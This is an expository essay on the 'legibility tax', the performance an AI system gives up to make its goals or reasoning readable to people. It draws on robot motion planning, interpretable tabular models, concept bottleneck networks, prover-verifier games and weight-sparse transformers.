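# What it costs an AI system to make its internal state readable to people

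## What a legibility cost is and how it is measured

An AI system can often do its task in a way that also shows people what it intends, what it knows or how it is reaching its answer. Doing so sometimes makes the system slower or less accurate, or requires more computing power. Researchers have measured this legibility cost in robots, cooperative games, prediction models and language models, using rather different methods.

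Suppose a robot arm has to pick up one of two cups that stand close together on a table. The shortest path runs nearly straight ahead, and for much of the way a person watching cannot tell which cup the arm is reaching for. If the arm swings wide, away from the wrong cup, the person can tell almost at once, but the hand travels further and arrives later. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) separated two properties that people often confuse. Predictable motion is what an observer who knows the goal would expect. Legible motion lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. The straight reach is predictable and the wide swing is legible, and their experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares this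 to handwriting, since people take some trouble to write clearly for a reader but write quickly, out of habit, in a diary.

Legibility is how quickly and correctly a given observer can infer a system's goal, knowledge or reasoning from what the system shows. The observer is a person, or a weaker model standing in for one. The internal state to be inferred differs by field. In robotics it is usually a goal, and sometimes a belief. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) deals with robots that help a user steer. These robots have no goal of their own, so their motion has to reveal what they believe the user wants and how sure they are. In cooperative games where each player sees different cards, the internal state is a player's knowledge and plan. In a prediction model it is the intermediate variables, which the model computes between input and answer. For a model that grades knee X-rays, one of these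 might be the presence of a bone spur. In a language model it is the reasoning steps, some of which the model may write out before its answer as a chain of thought.

These are very different things to read. A reader who picks one cup out of two learns a single bit, whereas a chain of thought may run to thousands of words, and a reader can follow every sentence and still miss a mistake. A legibility cost measured in one field therefore can't be applied to another without some argument that it carries over.

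The legibility tax is the performance of a system built for the task alone, minus the performance of the legible system on the same task:

tax = P(task only) − P(legible)

The term "legibility tax" comes from work on language models that solve school mathematics. A newer, related term, "monitorability tax", concerns how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour. The legibility tax is the performance of a baseline trained only for the task minus the performance of the legible system. If the baseline were the best possible system for the task, the tax could never be negative, because no legible system could outperform it. Negative taxes do occur in practice. Leike (2022) notes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that training a language model to behave as its developers intend has sometimes raised its benchmark scores. A negative tax means that the baseline had room to improve.

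### The weighted objective and the trade-off curve

A common way to build a legible system is to maximise a sum:

J(π) = V(π) + w · L(π)

Here π is the system's behaviour, V is the task value, L is a legibility score and w is a weight of zero or more. For robot motion, L is typically the probability that an observer gives to the true goal, averaged over the movement, with early moments counting more. At w = 0 the sum is just the task value, and maximising it yields the baseline. With a positive weight, a change that loses some task value is worth making whenever w times the gain in legibility exceeds the loss. So w is the amount of task value the designer will give up for one unit of legibility. When w is very large, the task value has almost no effect on which behaviour maximises the sum, and a robot arm may signal clearly that it is aiming for a cup but never reach it.

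The trade-off curve shows the highest task value reachable at each level of legibility. Any behaviour that maximises the weighted sum lies on this curve, because a behaviour with the same legibility and a higher task value would have a higher sum. The legibility cost at a given level is the difference between the curve's maximum task value and its task value at that level. A designer can trace the curve by increasing w from zero, but this misses any part that curves inward, because points on either side have a higher weighted sum. Maximising legibility under a limit on cost can reach those parts too. Dragan and Srinivasa did this with a limit on the cost of the motion. They showed that once the limit is reached, each step of the optimisation follows the slope of legibility minus λ times cost, which is the same kind of weighted sum with the weight on cost instead of legibility.

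In *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, Persiani and Hellström (2022) show the effect of changing the weight. They trained a simulated agent to cross tunnels containing obstacles and patches of four colours. The agent earns reward only on patches of its own colour, and hitting an obstacle ends the run. If an agent of another colour crosses a blue patch, an observer may wrongly conclude that its colour is blue, so the legible version steers round patches of other colours. The last column below gives the probability that a modelled observer assigns to the agent's true colour after seeing a single move.

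| Weight | Tunnels completed | Share of available reward collected | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.51 |

A blind guess among four colours would score 0.25, so an observer learns almost nothing from the baseline's moves. Increasing the weight from 0 to 1 raises legibility by 0.18 and lowers completion by 4 points. Increasing it from 1 to 5 raises legibility by only another 0.03 and lowers completion by another 8 points. With 200 runs per setting, a difference of about a point is probably noise, but it is clear enough that later gains in legibility reduce completion more than early ones. No person watched the runs. The modelled observer used the agent's own estimates of what each move is worth, and few human readers know a system that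 well.

The value of a weight is hard to interpret without knowing which term it multiplies and how that term is scaled. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, report a method, first presented at a 2021 workshop, for programs that search for a sequence of discrete actions. It generates up to 200 plans for a problem and picks the one with the highest legibility minus γ times plan length. With γ at zero, the chosen plans were on average 1.54 times as legible as the shortest plan and 2.09 times as long. Results varied widely by domain. In a campus-navigation domain, legibility rose by 32% for plans 10% longer, while in a block-stacking domain the plans grew to more than six times the shortest length, because loops of pointless actions kept raising the score. With γ at 0.1, the extra length disappeared, and so did nearly all the legibility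 gain. The same weight of 0.1 only mildly favors legibility in the tunnels, because there it multiplies legibility instead of length, and the two terms have different scales.

The sum J does not measure legibility. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (2022) compared several scoring schemes with human judgements and found that every reward-based scheme correlated negatively with those judgements. Those schemes added a penalty for path length to a legibility term. The penalty dominated, and people found the longer paths easier to read. The modelled score L can also keep rising after people have stopped benefiting. Dragan and Srinivasa showed each of 297 participants one of seven versions of a robot's reach, each version with a looser ceiling on cost than the last. Legibility to people peaked at the fourth version, and a ceiling eight times higher did not improve it. In a follow-up with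 90 people, the most exaggerated motion left viewers less confident and more likely to believe that the robot was heading for neither object.

### Units

The same pair of systems can give different figures for the legibility tax, depending on how it is measured. In an invented example, a task-only baseline answers 80% of questions correctly and a legible system answers 76%. The tax is 4 percentage points, which is also a 5% relative loss in accuracy (4 out of 80) and a 20% increase in errors (from 20 to 24 per hundred questions). If the legible system can get back to 80% by using 1.5 times as many tokens, the fragments of words in which a language model reads and writes, the same tax can be expressed as 50% more compute.

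The better the baseline, the more the measured cost differs between units. In the tunnels above, the heaviest weight cut completion from 99% to 87%, a drop of 12 points, or about 12% in relative terms. Failures rose from 1 run in a hundred to 13. For a system whose mistakes do harm, the number of failures is surely the figure to look at, and papers that report only accuracy leave the reader to calculate it.

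Leike suggests measuring the tax in compute. If the more aligned model needs T% more compute at the time of use to match the baseline's score, the tax is T%. A model that must always produce two answers and keep the better one has a 100% tax. Leike adds that producing four answers on a tenth of tasks would be a 40% tax, but by the same rule it should be 30%, since one of the four answers was needed anyway. This unit is appealing because it converts into money, though whether the money matters depends on the use. Leike thinks a 10% tax might be prohibitive for a company whose customers can easily switch, but a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable for AI systems doing alignment research.

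Measuring the tax in compute assumes that more compute can recover the lost accuracy. If the hypothetical legible system levelled off at 78% however long it wrote, its tax would be 2 percentage points when measured in accuracy but would have no finite value when measured in compute.

### Choices that decide the result

A measured legibility cost depends on the unit, how strong the baseline is, whether the legible system and the baseline had the same compute, who the observer is, and whether the measurement includes what the observer gains.

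The first two are hard to keep apart. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained one language model only to solve school mathematics problems correctly and another to solve them in a way that a much smaller model could check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the resulting accuracies as 80% and 60%, a tax of 20 points. Kim and Lee's own test, which used smaller models and much the same kind of training, gave 57.0% and 22.3%, a tax of about 35 points. They acknowledge that their checkable model had no chance to reason before writing its proof, and that this may be a main cause of the gap. Kirchner and colleagues say their measurement may also be too pessimistic, because their model had to reason in the same text that was being trained for legibility. Some of the measured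 tax may therefore come from the lack of separate space to reason. Matching compute can instead raise the measured tax. If the invented baseline also got 1.5 times the tokens and rose to 83%, the legible system at 80% would still be 3 points behind.

Legibility depends on the observer. Kirchner and colleagues varied the size of the small model that checked the solver's answers. Training was stable when the checker had roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the solver's compute. A checker ten times smaller than that range produced weak solvers and one as large as the solver produced strong ones, but in both cases the answers were hard to read. The human judges had 45 seconds per solution, and a more patient reader would presumably draw the line between legible and illegible elsewhere. People also differ in what they expect. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people how they expected a two-armed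 robot to reach for a bottle, each described a different motion for a different reason; one thought the hand was too big and would knock over the other object, and another expected the robot to push against that object as a prop. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility* found that, in a logistics domain, the most legible plan scored about three times as high as the shortest plan when the observer saw every action, but only 15% higher when the observer missed most of the details.

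Whether legibility has a cost may depend on whether we measure the robot alone or the robot and person together. A robot arm that swings wide to show which cup it is reaching for is slower, but the person across the table can reach for the other cup sooner, so the pair may finish earlier than they would have with the quicker arm. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, tested such motion in a physical task shared between a person and a robot, and the results suggested better task performance and smoother collaboration.

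"Legibility" refers to several different quantities. In robotics, it means how well people can infer a robot's goal. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, complain that work on language models defines it inconsistently. Kirchner and colleagues define it as how well a weak verifier can reject bad answers, while others ask human readers or have an AI judge rate the text. Roytburg and colleagues instead measure whether a weaker model can finish a problem when given part of a stronger model's reasoning. Among the twelve models they tested, GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate and the least repetitive, but it ranked eleventh at helping a weaker model. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first at helping a weaker model and eleventh for repetitiveness. Which of the two is more legible depends on whether the reader wants a short text or a thorough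 one, so any legibility tax computed from these measures depends on that too.

Researchers have drawn four views from measurements of this kind. The first is that an understandable model need not be less accurate. The second, whose best evidence comes from robotics, is that the benefits of legible behaviour outweigh its drawbacks when a person must respond to it. The third, best supported by work on cooperative games, is that the highest-scoring behaviour is often unreadable to people. The fourth is that legibility and performance do conflict within a single model, so a separate translator should do the explaining. The disputes between these views are about whether readable reasoning makes a language model less accurate, whether that loss grows as models become more capable, and whether the readable signal reflects what the system is computing.

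## The view that an understandable model need not be less accurate

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known argument for this view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. Her claim concerns data in tables whose columns mean something to the people who work with them, such as a person's age or number of earlier arrests. She finds that once an analyst has prepared such columns with care, complicated methods such as deep neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than simple ones such as short lists of if-then rules and logistic regression. Boosted trees add up hundreds of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the columns into a probability.

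Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It takes more than 130 inputs, and its owner keeps the formula secret. A program called CORELS produced a list of three rules from data on Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The list and COMPAS had similar rates of true and false alarms on the Broward County data. Long questionnaires are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, nearly three-quarters of 130-item forms will have at least one error.

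However, matching COMPAS is easier than matching the best machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS from surveys without any learning algorithm. Rudin notes that it would count as interpretable if its owner published the formula. Rudin's better evidence for the general claim includes studies of rearrest, using many definitions of it, which found standard and interpretable learning methods about equally accurate. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO also ran a competition whose entrants had to build a black box that predicts loan default and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues instead entered a model that people could read directly, and Rudin reports that interpretable models and black boxes performed equally well on that data.

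CORELS picks the rule list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ · (number of rules)

This is the weighted sum J rewritten as a quantity to minimize, with the number of rules as the measure of illegibility. At λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces error by at least one percentage point. It found the best possible list for Broward County in under a minute. But problems of this kind are computationally hard in general, and Rudin concedes that a readable model can take much more of an analyst's time. Part of the burden of legibility is therefore extra labour rather than lost accuracy. Rudin argues that in high-stakes decisions this labour costs less than a flawed model.

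Rudin also argues that making a model understandable can improve accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the analysts could read the models, they found faults in the data and false assumptions about its origin, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. A benchmark with fixed data can't measure this gain because nobody corrects the data. Rudin gives no figure for the improvement, and this is one project, though the same could plausibly happen with any messy dataset.

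### Why an accurate simple model might exist

Rudin's explanation for these results starts from the fact that a limited amount of data rarely singles out one best model. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models that do nearly as well as the best one:

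R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

The Rashomon set contains the models in a given class whose error on the training data is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest error in that class. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that falls inside the set. The argument is that if the ratio is large and the models in the set are varied, at least one of them is probably simple.

A small set of simple models may be enough to include a good one. If the simple models are scattered at random among the complex ones, and a share r of the complex models is good, the chance that n simple models all miss the good set is about (1 − r)ⁿ. When r is 1% and n is 526, that chance is about 0.5%. For a class of 100,000 complex models of which 1% are good, Semenova and colleagues calculate that 526 simple models are enough to guarantee with 99% probability that the simple class performs almost as well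 as the complex one. If only 0.1% of the complex models are good, the number rises to 5,156.

Simple models are not a random sample of complex ones, and Semenova and colleagues call the example artificial. Short rule lists have much in common, so if one can't express some pattern in the data, the others may fail too. The paper therefore gives a more realistic condition, which requires that small changes to a model change its error only slightly and that every complex model have a simple one close to it. Even then, the Rashomon set that matters for prediction depends on error on future data, which nobody can measure. "Simple" here means only that the model belongs to a smaller class, so a person may still be unable to read it.

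An analyst can look for indirect signs that the Rashomon set is large. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* suggests running several different kinds of algorithm on the same data. If they score about the same, the set is probably large and a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats this rule of thumb. Semenova and colleagues also made the model class larger, for instance by moving from shallow decision trees to deep ones. On all 52 datasets they tried, the training error first fell and then levelled off, while the Rashomon ratio shrank.

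A simple model inside the Rashomon set may have an error as much as the tolerance θ above that of the best model, so the argument already allows for a loss of accuracy of that size. If somebody invents a better kind of model, the lowest error falls, and a readable model that used to be inside the set may drop out of it without having changed. This may well have happened with tabular data since Rudin wrote.

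### Additive models against the best black boxes

The readable models that do best on tables are mostly additive. A generalised additive model predicts with a sum of separate terms:

prediction = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Each term in a generalized additive model depends on a single column and can take any shape, so an analyst can plot it as a curve and see, for example, how predicted risk changes with age. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute calls these curves shape functions. The explainable boosting machine, a popular version of the model, learns the curves with small decision trees. It also adds terms for some pairs of columns, which an analyst can plot as heat maps, but it cannot represent a pattern that depends on three columns at once.

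Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven additive models with seven common machine learning models on twenty datasets. They searched widely for good settings, with 68,500 model runs in all, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability for tabular data. This is a fairly weak claim, because additive models could still be somewhat worse on average even if gains in interpretability don't always reduce accuracy.

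A larger comparison suggests that they are. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) selected from 1,053 datasets the 51 that they judged realistic prediction problems. They rated 16 kinds of model with Elo scores, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points corresponds to ten wins for every loss. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, has a rating of 1000 with its default settings. For the tuned ratings below, they tried 200 further settings of each model and combined the most useful versions. The last column shows how much lower the best model's error was, averaged over the datasets.

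| Model | Type | Elo, default | Elo, tuned and combined | Best model's error is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | neural network | 1246 | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 1206 | 1532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 1432 | 1489 | 7.6% |
| XGBoost | boosted trees | 1229 | 1446 | 9.1% |
| Explainable boosting machine | additive | 1202 | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | averaged trees | 1000 | 1201 | 14.9% |
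| Linear or logistic regression | weighted sum | 856 | 919 | 30.6% |

With default settings, the explainable boosting machine is level with LightGBM and close to XGBoost, although CatBoost is well ahead of all three. Tuning improves LightGBM by 326 points but the explainable boosting machine by only 90, after which LightGBM should win on about four datasets in five. This difference in gains may explain why some accounts are more favourable to the explainable boosting machine. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes it as competitive with XGBoost, based on a few familiar datasets in the documentation of the model's own toolkit. In *TabArena*, a tuned XGBoost would beat it about 70% of the time.

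The difference in errors is smaller than the difference in wins. If the explainable boosting machine made 100 mistakes on a typical dataset, the best model would make about 86 and LightGBM about 93. The explainable boosting machine also closes roughly two-thirds of the gap in error between linear regression and the strongest neural network, so most of what the complicated models gain over linear regression is available in a form that people can plot. Its tuned version also predicts faster, taking 0.2 seconds for a thousand rows, compared with 2.6 for LightGBM and 10.3 for RealMLP.

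Black-box models have improved since then. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on a very large number of tables. Given the known rows of a new table, it predicts the missing answers without further training. In 2025 such models led only on small datasets. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the top ten methods on the TabArena leaderboard were all either tabular foundation models or automated systems that tune and combine many models, so none was an additive model. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the foundation model TabPFN had an average score of 0.854 over 49 classification datasets, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost, a difference of 0.026 (95% confidence interval 0.010 to 0.047). In November 2026 *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) reported that a newer model ranked first on eight benchmarks without tuning to individual datasets.

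Unless additive models have improved as quickly as the leading models, they now give up more accuracy to be readable than they did in 2025, and more still than when Rudin wrote. On all six leaderboards that use Elo, the confidence interval for NVIDIA's best model overlaps with that of its nearest outside rival. Similar scores can be a sign of a large Rashomon set, but the rule of thumb applies to agreement between different kinds of algorithm, and several foundation models are closer to one kind. A foundation model that people can read would be better evidence that an understandable model need not be less accurate. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) is one attempt, built on local linear models.

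For many uses, the remaining gap in accuracy will not matter. A bank that can show an applicant the exact curve relating debt to risk may accept a few more errors, particularly if the curve helps its analysts notice that a column of data is wrong. Kruschel and colleagues are right that an analyst shouldn't assume a loss before trying a readable model. On the 2025 figures, though, an analyst who wants the last few percent of accuracy should expect to lose some of it by choosing one.

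### Concept bottlenecks

Rudin's claim depends on data with meaningful columns, which images lack because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor. For images, Rudin points to networks that compare patches of a new photograph with stored patches from the training images. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head resembles that of one sparrow in the training set and its throat resembles that of another. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black boxes their designers derived them from.

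Koh, Nguyen and colleagues took a different route in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), where the network first has to produce the meaningful columns. It works in two stages. The first stage takes the input, say a knee X-ray, and gives a score to each concept on a fixed list, such as "bone spur" or "narrow joint space". The second stage sees only those scores and computes the answer from them. Take an invented second stage that grades the severity of arthritis as

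severity = 0.5 + 2 · (bone spur) + 1.5 · (narrow joint space)

If the first stage scores the bone spur at 0.1 and the narrow joint space at 0.8, the grade is 1.9. A radiologist who can see a bone spur changes the 0.1 to 1, and the grade rises to 3.7. The radiologist couldn't correct an ordinary network this way, because none of its internal numbers has an agreed meaning.

Koh and colleagues tested this approach on knee X-rays and photographs of birds. Accuracy was competitive with that of ordinary networks, and it improved significantly when the researchers replaced mistaken concept scores with correct ones. A model that is slightly less accurate than an ordinary network on its own may therefore be more accurate when an expert corrects it, though this takes the expert's time.

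Somebody also has to label the concepts in the training data. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, say that the expert knowledge and labour this takes have held back wider use of these models. A large language model can supply the labels instead, but they may be wrong, so Li and Huai estimate how uncertain each label is and account for that in training.

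The main objection to concept bottlenecks is leakage, in which concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. This can happen because the scores are usually numbers between 0 and 1, not a plain yes or no. If two species of bird are identical on every concept in the list, a model that used only those concepts couldn't tell them apart. But if the designer trains both stages together to get the species right, the first stage can learn to give "red wing" a score of 0.91 for one species and 0.97 for the other, and the second stage can learn to use the difference. A person reads both scores as "the wing is red". Part of the model's accuracy then comes from information the reader can't see, which makes the model less legible.

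Leakage also undermines corrections. When an expert changes a score from 0.91 to 1, this removes the hidden signal along with the uncertainty, so the answer may get worse even though the concept is now right. A simple check for leakage is to compare how well the second stage does with the network's scores and with the true concept values. If it does better with the scores, they probably contain something other than the concepts.

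Researchers have several replies, and the most direct is to round every score to 0 or 1, which removes the small differences. A rounded model loses accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete, but that loss arguably shows how much accuracy the model gives up by relying only on the list. Rounding doesn't fully solve the problem, because a long row of yes-or-no answers can still encode hidden information if some of them are allowed to be wrong.

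Another reply is that leakage is a sign that the concept list is too short. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) identifies two causes of leakage, an insufficient set of concepts and too weak a concept predictor, and reports that fixing both makes a model without leakage competitive with leaky ones. If a specialist could name the feature that separates the two birds, the network could use it as a concept instead of leaking it. This works where experts already have words for everything that matters, as they may for arthritis of the knee. Where they don't, a designer can add an explicit side channel for the leftover information. People can't read what the channel carries, but the designer can measure how much of the accuracy depends on it.

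I take it as settled by none of these replies that bottlenecks are free.

 

### Language models

A language model's input is a string of tokens, from which the network builds its own useful features. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) adds a layer in which each neuron represents one human concept. The method handles text classification datasets of more than 500,000 samples without the expense of using a model such as GPT-4 to label the concepts. Classification is a favourable case, because a few dozen concepts may be enough to sort reviews into good and bad. To write arbitrary text, a model needs grammar, facts, tone and much else that no list will cover, and whatever the list omits must pass through some unlabelled channel or be lost. Good results in classification are therefore weak evidence about open-ended writing.

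Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead let the network learn its own concepts but simplified its wiring. Today's language models are transformers, and ordinary transformers are dense, which means that nearly every neuron connects to every channel it could read from or write to. A single neuron may also take part in many unrelated computations. The researchers, all at OpenAI, trained small transformers on Python code, and after every training step they kept the largest connection weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept fell gradually over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero.

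To measure legibility, they wrote 20 small tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it. They removed neurons and channels by freezing them at their average activity, and continued as long as the loss stayed at or below 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct option a probability of about 86%. The remaining parts are the circuit for that task. The legibility score is the average number of connections in these circuits, and lower is better.

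When sparse and dense models predicted code equally well, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller. The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, then copies the type of quotation mark to the end of the string. Deleting a circuit from the full network badly damaged performance on that circuit's task, so the network relies on it.

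The researchers correctly predicted how one circuit would fail, which is the best evidence that they understood it. The circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a bracket signal over all the text so far. Because a very long list should dilute that average, they expected the model to close the brackets wrongly, and it did. Long lists also caused this error in dense models of similar ability.

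With the total number of weights fixed, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions, so the number of nonzero weights determines the trade-off between circuit size and capability. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves predictions and shrinks circuits together, because the connections are spread over more neurons and each neuron needs fewer. But Gao and colleagues say that keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge.

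Sparse models do much worse on compute, needing 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. Better engineering could remove some of this overhead. Much of it arises because graphics chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers but slow at picking out scattered ones. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for block multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. In Leike's unit, using 100 times as much compute is a tax of 9,900%, close to the highest Leike thought acceptable.

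The sparse models support Rudin's view if networks are compared at equal capability, since a far more readable network then exists, much as the Rashomon argument would lead one to hope. But given the same compute, the readable network is far less capable. The Rashomon argument is about whether a simple and accurate model exists, not how much compute it takes to find or run one. It also relies on limited data leaving many models nearly tied in accuracy, and it is doubtful how far that applies to a network trained on billions of words.

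Circuit size is also only a proxy for how well people can understand a circuit. The researchers worked through three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also did other things. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of whole circuits and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models. This makes it less likely that the readable circuits were exceptions. It doesn't resolve Gao and colleagues' own concern that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

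The view is therefore well supported for tables with meaningful columns, where an interpretable model often loses little accuracy and sometimes none, though the loss has probably grown with the latest black boxes. For images, it holds where experts can name what matters and the concept scores don't carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. Nobody has yet trained a general-purpose language model that is readable in this sense and affordable to run. Rudin proposes that organisations introducing a black box for high-stakes decisions should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. For a table, that means fitting a few more models, and it would replace a general argument about trade-offs with a measurement for that problem.

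## The view that legible behaviour repays its cost when a person must respond

The strongest case for giving up some efficiency for legibility comes from robotics, because the person's response is part of the task. Someone sharing a workbench with a robot arm has a second or two to work out where the arm is going, and what they do next depends on the answer. An analyst studying a readable model of a table of data can take a day. On this view, a longer path for the arm is a net loss only if the person gains less than the arm loses.

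### Inferring a goal from part of a path

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa call motion predictable when an observer who knows the goal can infer the path, and legible when an observer who has seen only part of the path can infer the goal.

Both inferences assume that people expect a robot to be efficient. Dragan and Srinivasa represent efficiency by assigning each path a cost C. If people expect the hand to take the shortest route, C is the length of the path. The most predictable path to a goal is the one with the lowest cost, and the predictability score of any other path is exp(−C), which falls towards zero as the cost rises.

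Legibility requires a probability for each possible goal. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal, given the path so far, is proportional to its probability beforehand times the probability of seeing that path if the goal were the true one. A slightly wasteful path shouldn't astonish anybody, so the model makes paths exponentially less probable as they get more costly instead of ruling them out. The probability of the path so far is then the share of all possible paths to the goal that begin this way, with cheap paths counting more. Nobody can add up infinitely many paths directly, so Dragan and Srinivasa approximate each sum using its cheapest path. The result is

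P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) · P(G) · exp( V_G(S) − C(path so far) − V_G(Q) )

G is a possible goal, S is the starting position and Q is where the hand is now. V_G(S) and V_G(Q) are the costs of the cheapest paths to G from S and Q. P(G) is the probability of the goal before the robot moves, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to one. The exponent is minus the extra cost of reaching G by this path instead of the cheapest one. The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out, and the observer compares the goals by how much closer the hand has come to each of them.

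In an invented example, two cups stand 80 cm in front of a robot's hand, one 10 cm to the right of centre and the other 10 cm to the left. The robot is reaching for the right-hand cup. The observer expects short paths, with a penalty of one unit for every 10 cm, and initially thinks both cups are equally likely targets. The table shows the moment when the hand has moved 40 cm forward, for a straight reach and for three that veer to the right until that moment and then turn towards the cup.

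| Hand's position to the right of centre | Distance left to right cup | Distance left to left cup | Probability of right cup | Length of whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm (straight reach) | 40.3 cm | 42.7 cm | 56% | 80.6 cm |
| 20 cm | 41.2 cm | 50.0 cm | 71% | 86.0 cm |
| 40 cm | 50.0 cm | 64.0 cm | 80% | 106.6 cm |
| 80 cm | 80.6 cm | 98.5 cm | 86% | 170.1 cm |

On the straight reach, the right cup is only 2.4 cm closer than the left one, or 0.24 units of cost, so the odds in its favour are exp(0.24), about 1.27 to 1. Veering to 20 cm lengthens the path by 5 cm, or 7%, but raises the odds to 2.4 to 1, because it takes the hand much further from the left cup and only slightly further from the right one. Raising the probability of the right cup by another 9 percentage points adds a further 21 cm, and the next 6 points add more than 60 cm.

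The legibility score averages this probability over the whole movement:

L = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

Here G* is the true goal, t is the time since the start and f(t) is the weight on each moment. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest f(t) = T − t, where T is the total duration, so early moments count most. Suppose the hand moves forward at a steady speed and we look only at the moments when it is 20, 40 and 60 cm forward. The weights are then in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1. The straight reach gives the true goal probabilities of 52%, 56% and 66%, for a score of 0.56. The reach that veers to 20 cm gives 58%, 71% and 76%, for a score of 0.65.

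Animators have long exaggerated movements to make them clear. Dragan and Srinivasa's robot also exaggerated its movements when they maximised the score, although they hadn't programmed it to do so.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the model online with 432 people, who watched videos of a moving dot, the two-armed robot HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects. To measure legibility, they asked viewers to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal, and gave more points for earlier correct answers. Legible reaches averaged 6.75 points and predictable ones 5.73, compared with an expected 2.5 for guessing at random moments. Legible motion scored higher, as the model predicted, but the type of motion accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores. They attribute this mainly to the difficulty of finding the cost function each observer has in mind. For HERB, viewers found that the supposedly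 predictable reach matched their expectations no better than the legible one.

### How far the motion may stray

In the example, the probability of the right cup keeps rising however far the hand swings. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, showed that this can happen in general. With two goals and a cost based on squared speed, a wider swing always raises the score, so a program that maximises the score alone will push the path outwards without end. They therefore set a ceiling β on the cost of the path:

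C(path) ≤ β

They call the paths under this ceiling a trust region because they trust their model of the observer only there. The model's weakness is its fixed list of goals, whose probabilities must add up to one. If the hand moves far to the right, the model gives the right-hand cup a high probability, but a person may conclude that the robot has broken down or has some other goal.

The experiment with seven ceilings showed viewers a dot moving slowly towards one of two goals in a 28-second video. The lowest ceiling allowed only the straight path, and the others doubled from 10 to 320. Legibility to viewers stopped improving after the fourth ceiling. Dragan and Srinivasa had predicted that scores would fall at the highest ceilings, but they found no significant fall. One possible reason is that viewers at a ceiling of 320 tended either to answer almost at once or to wait until the end,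 so the average could stay high even if the middle of the movement was confusing.

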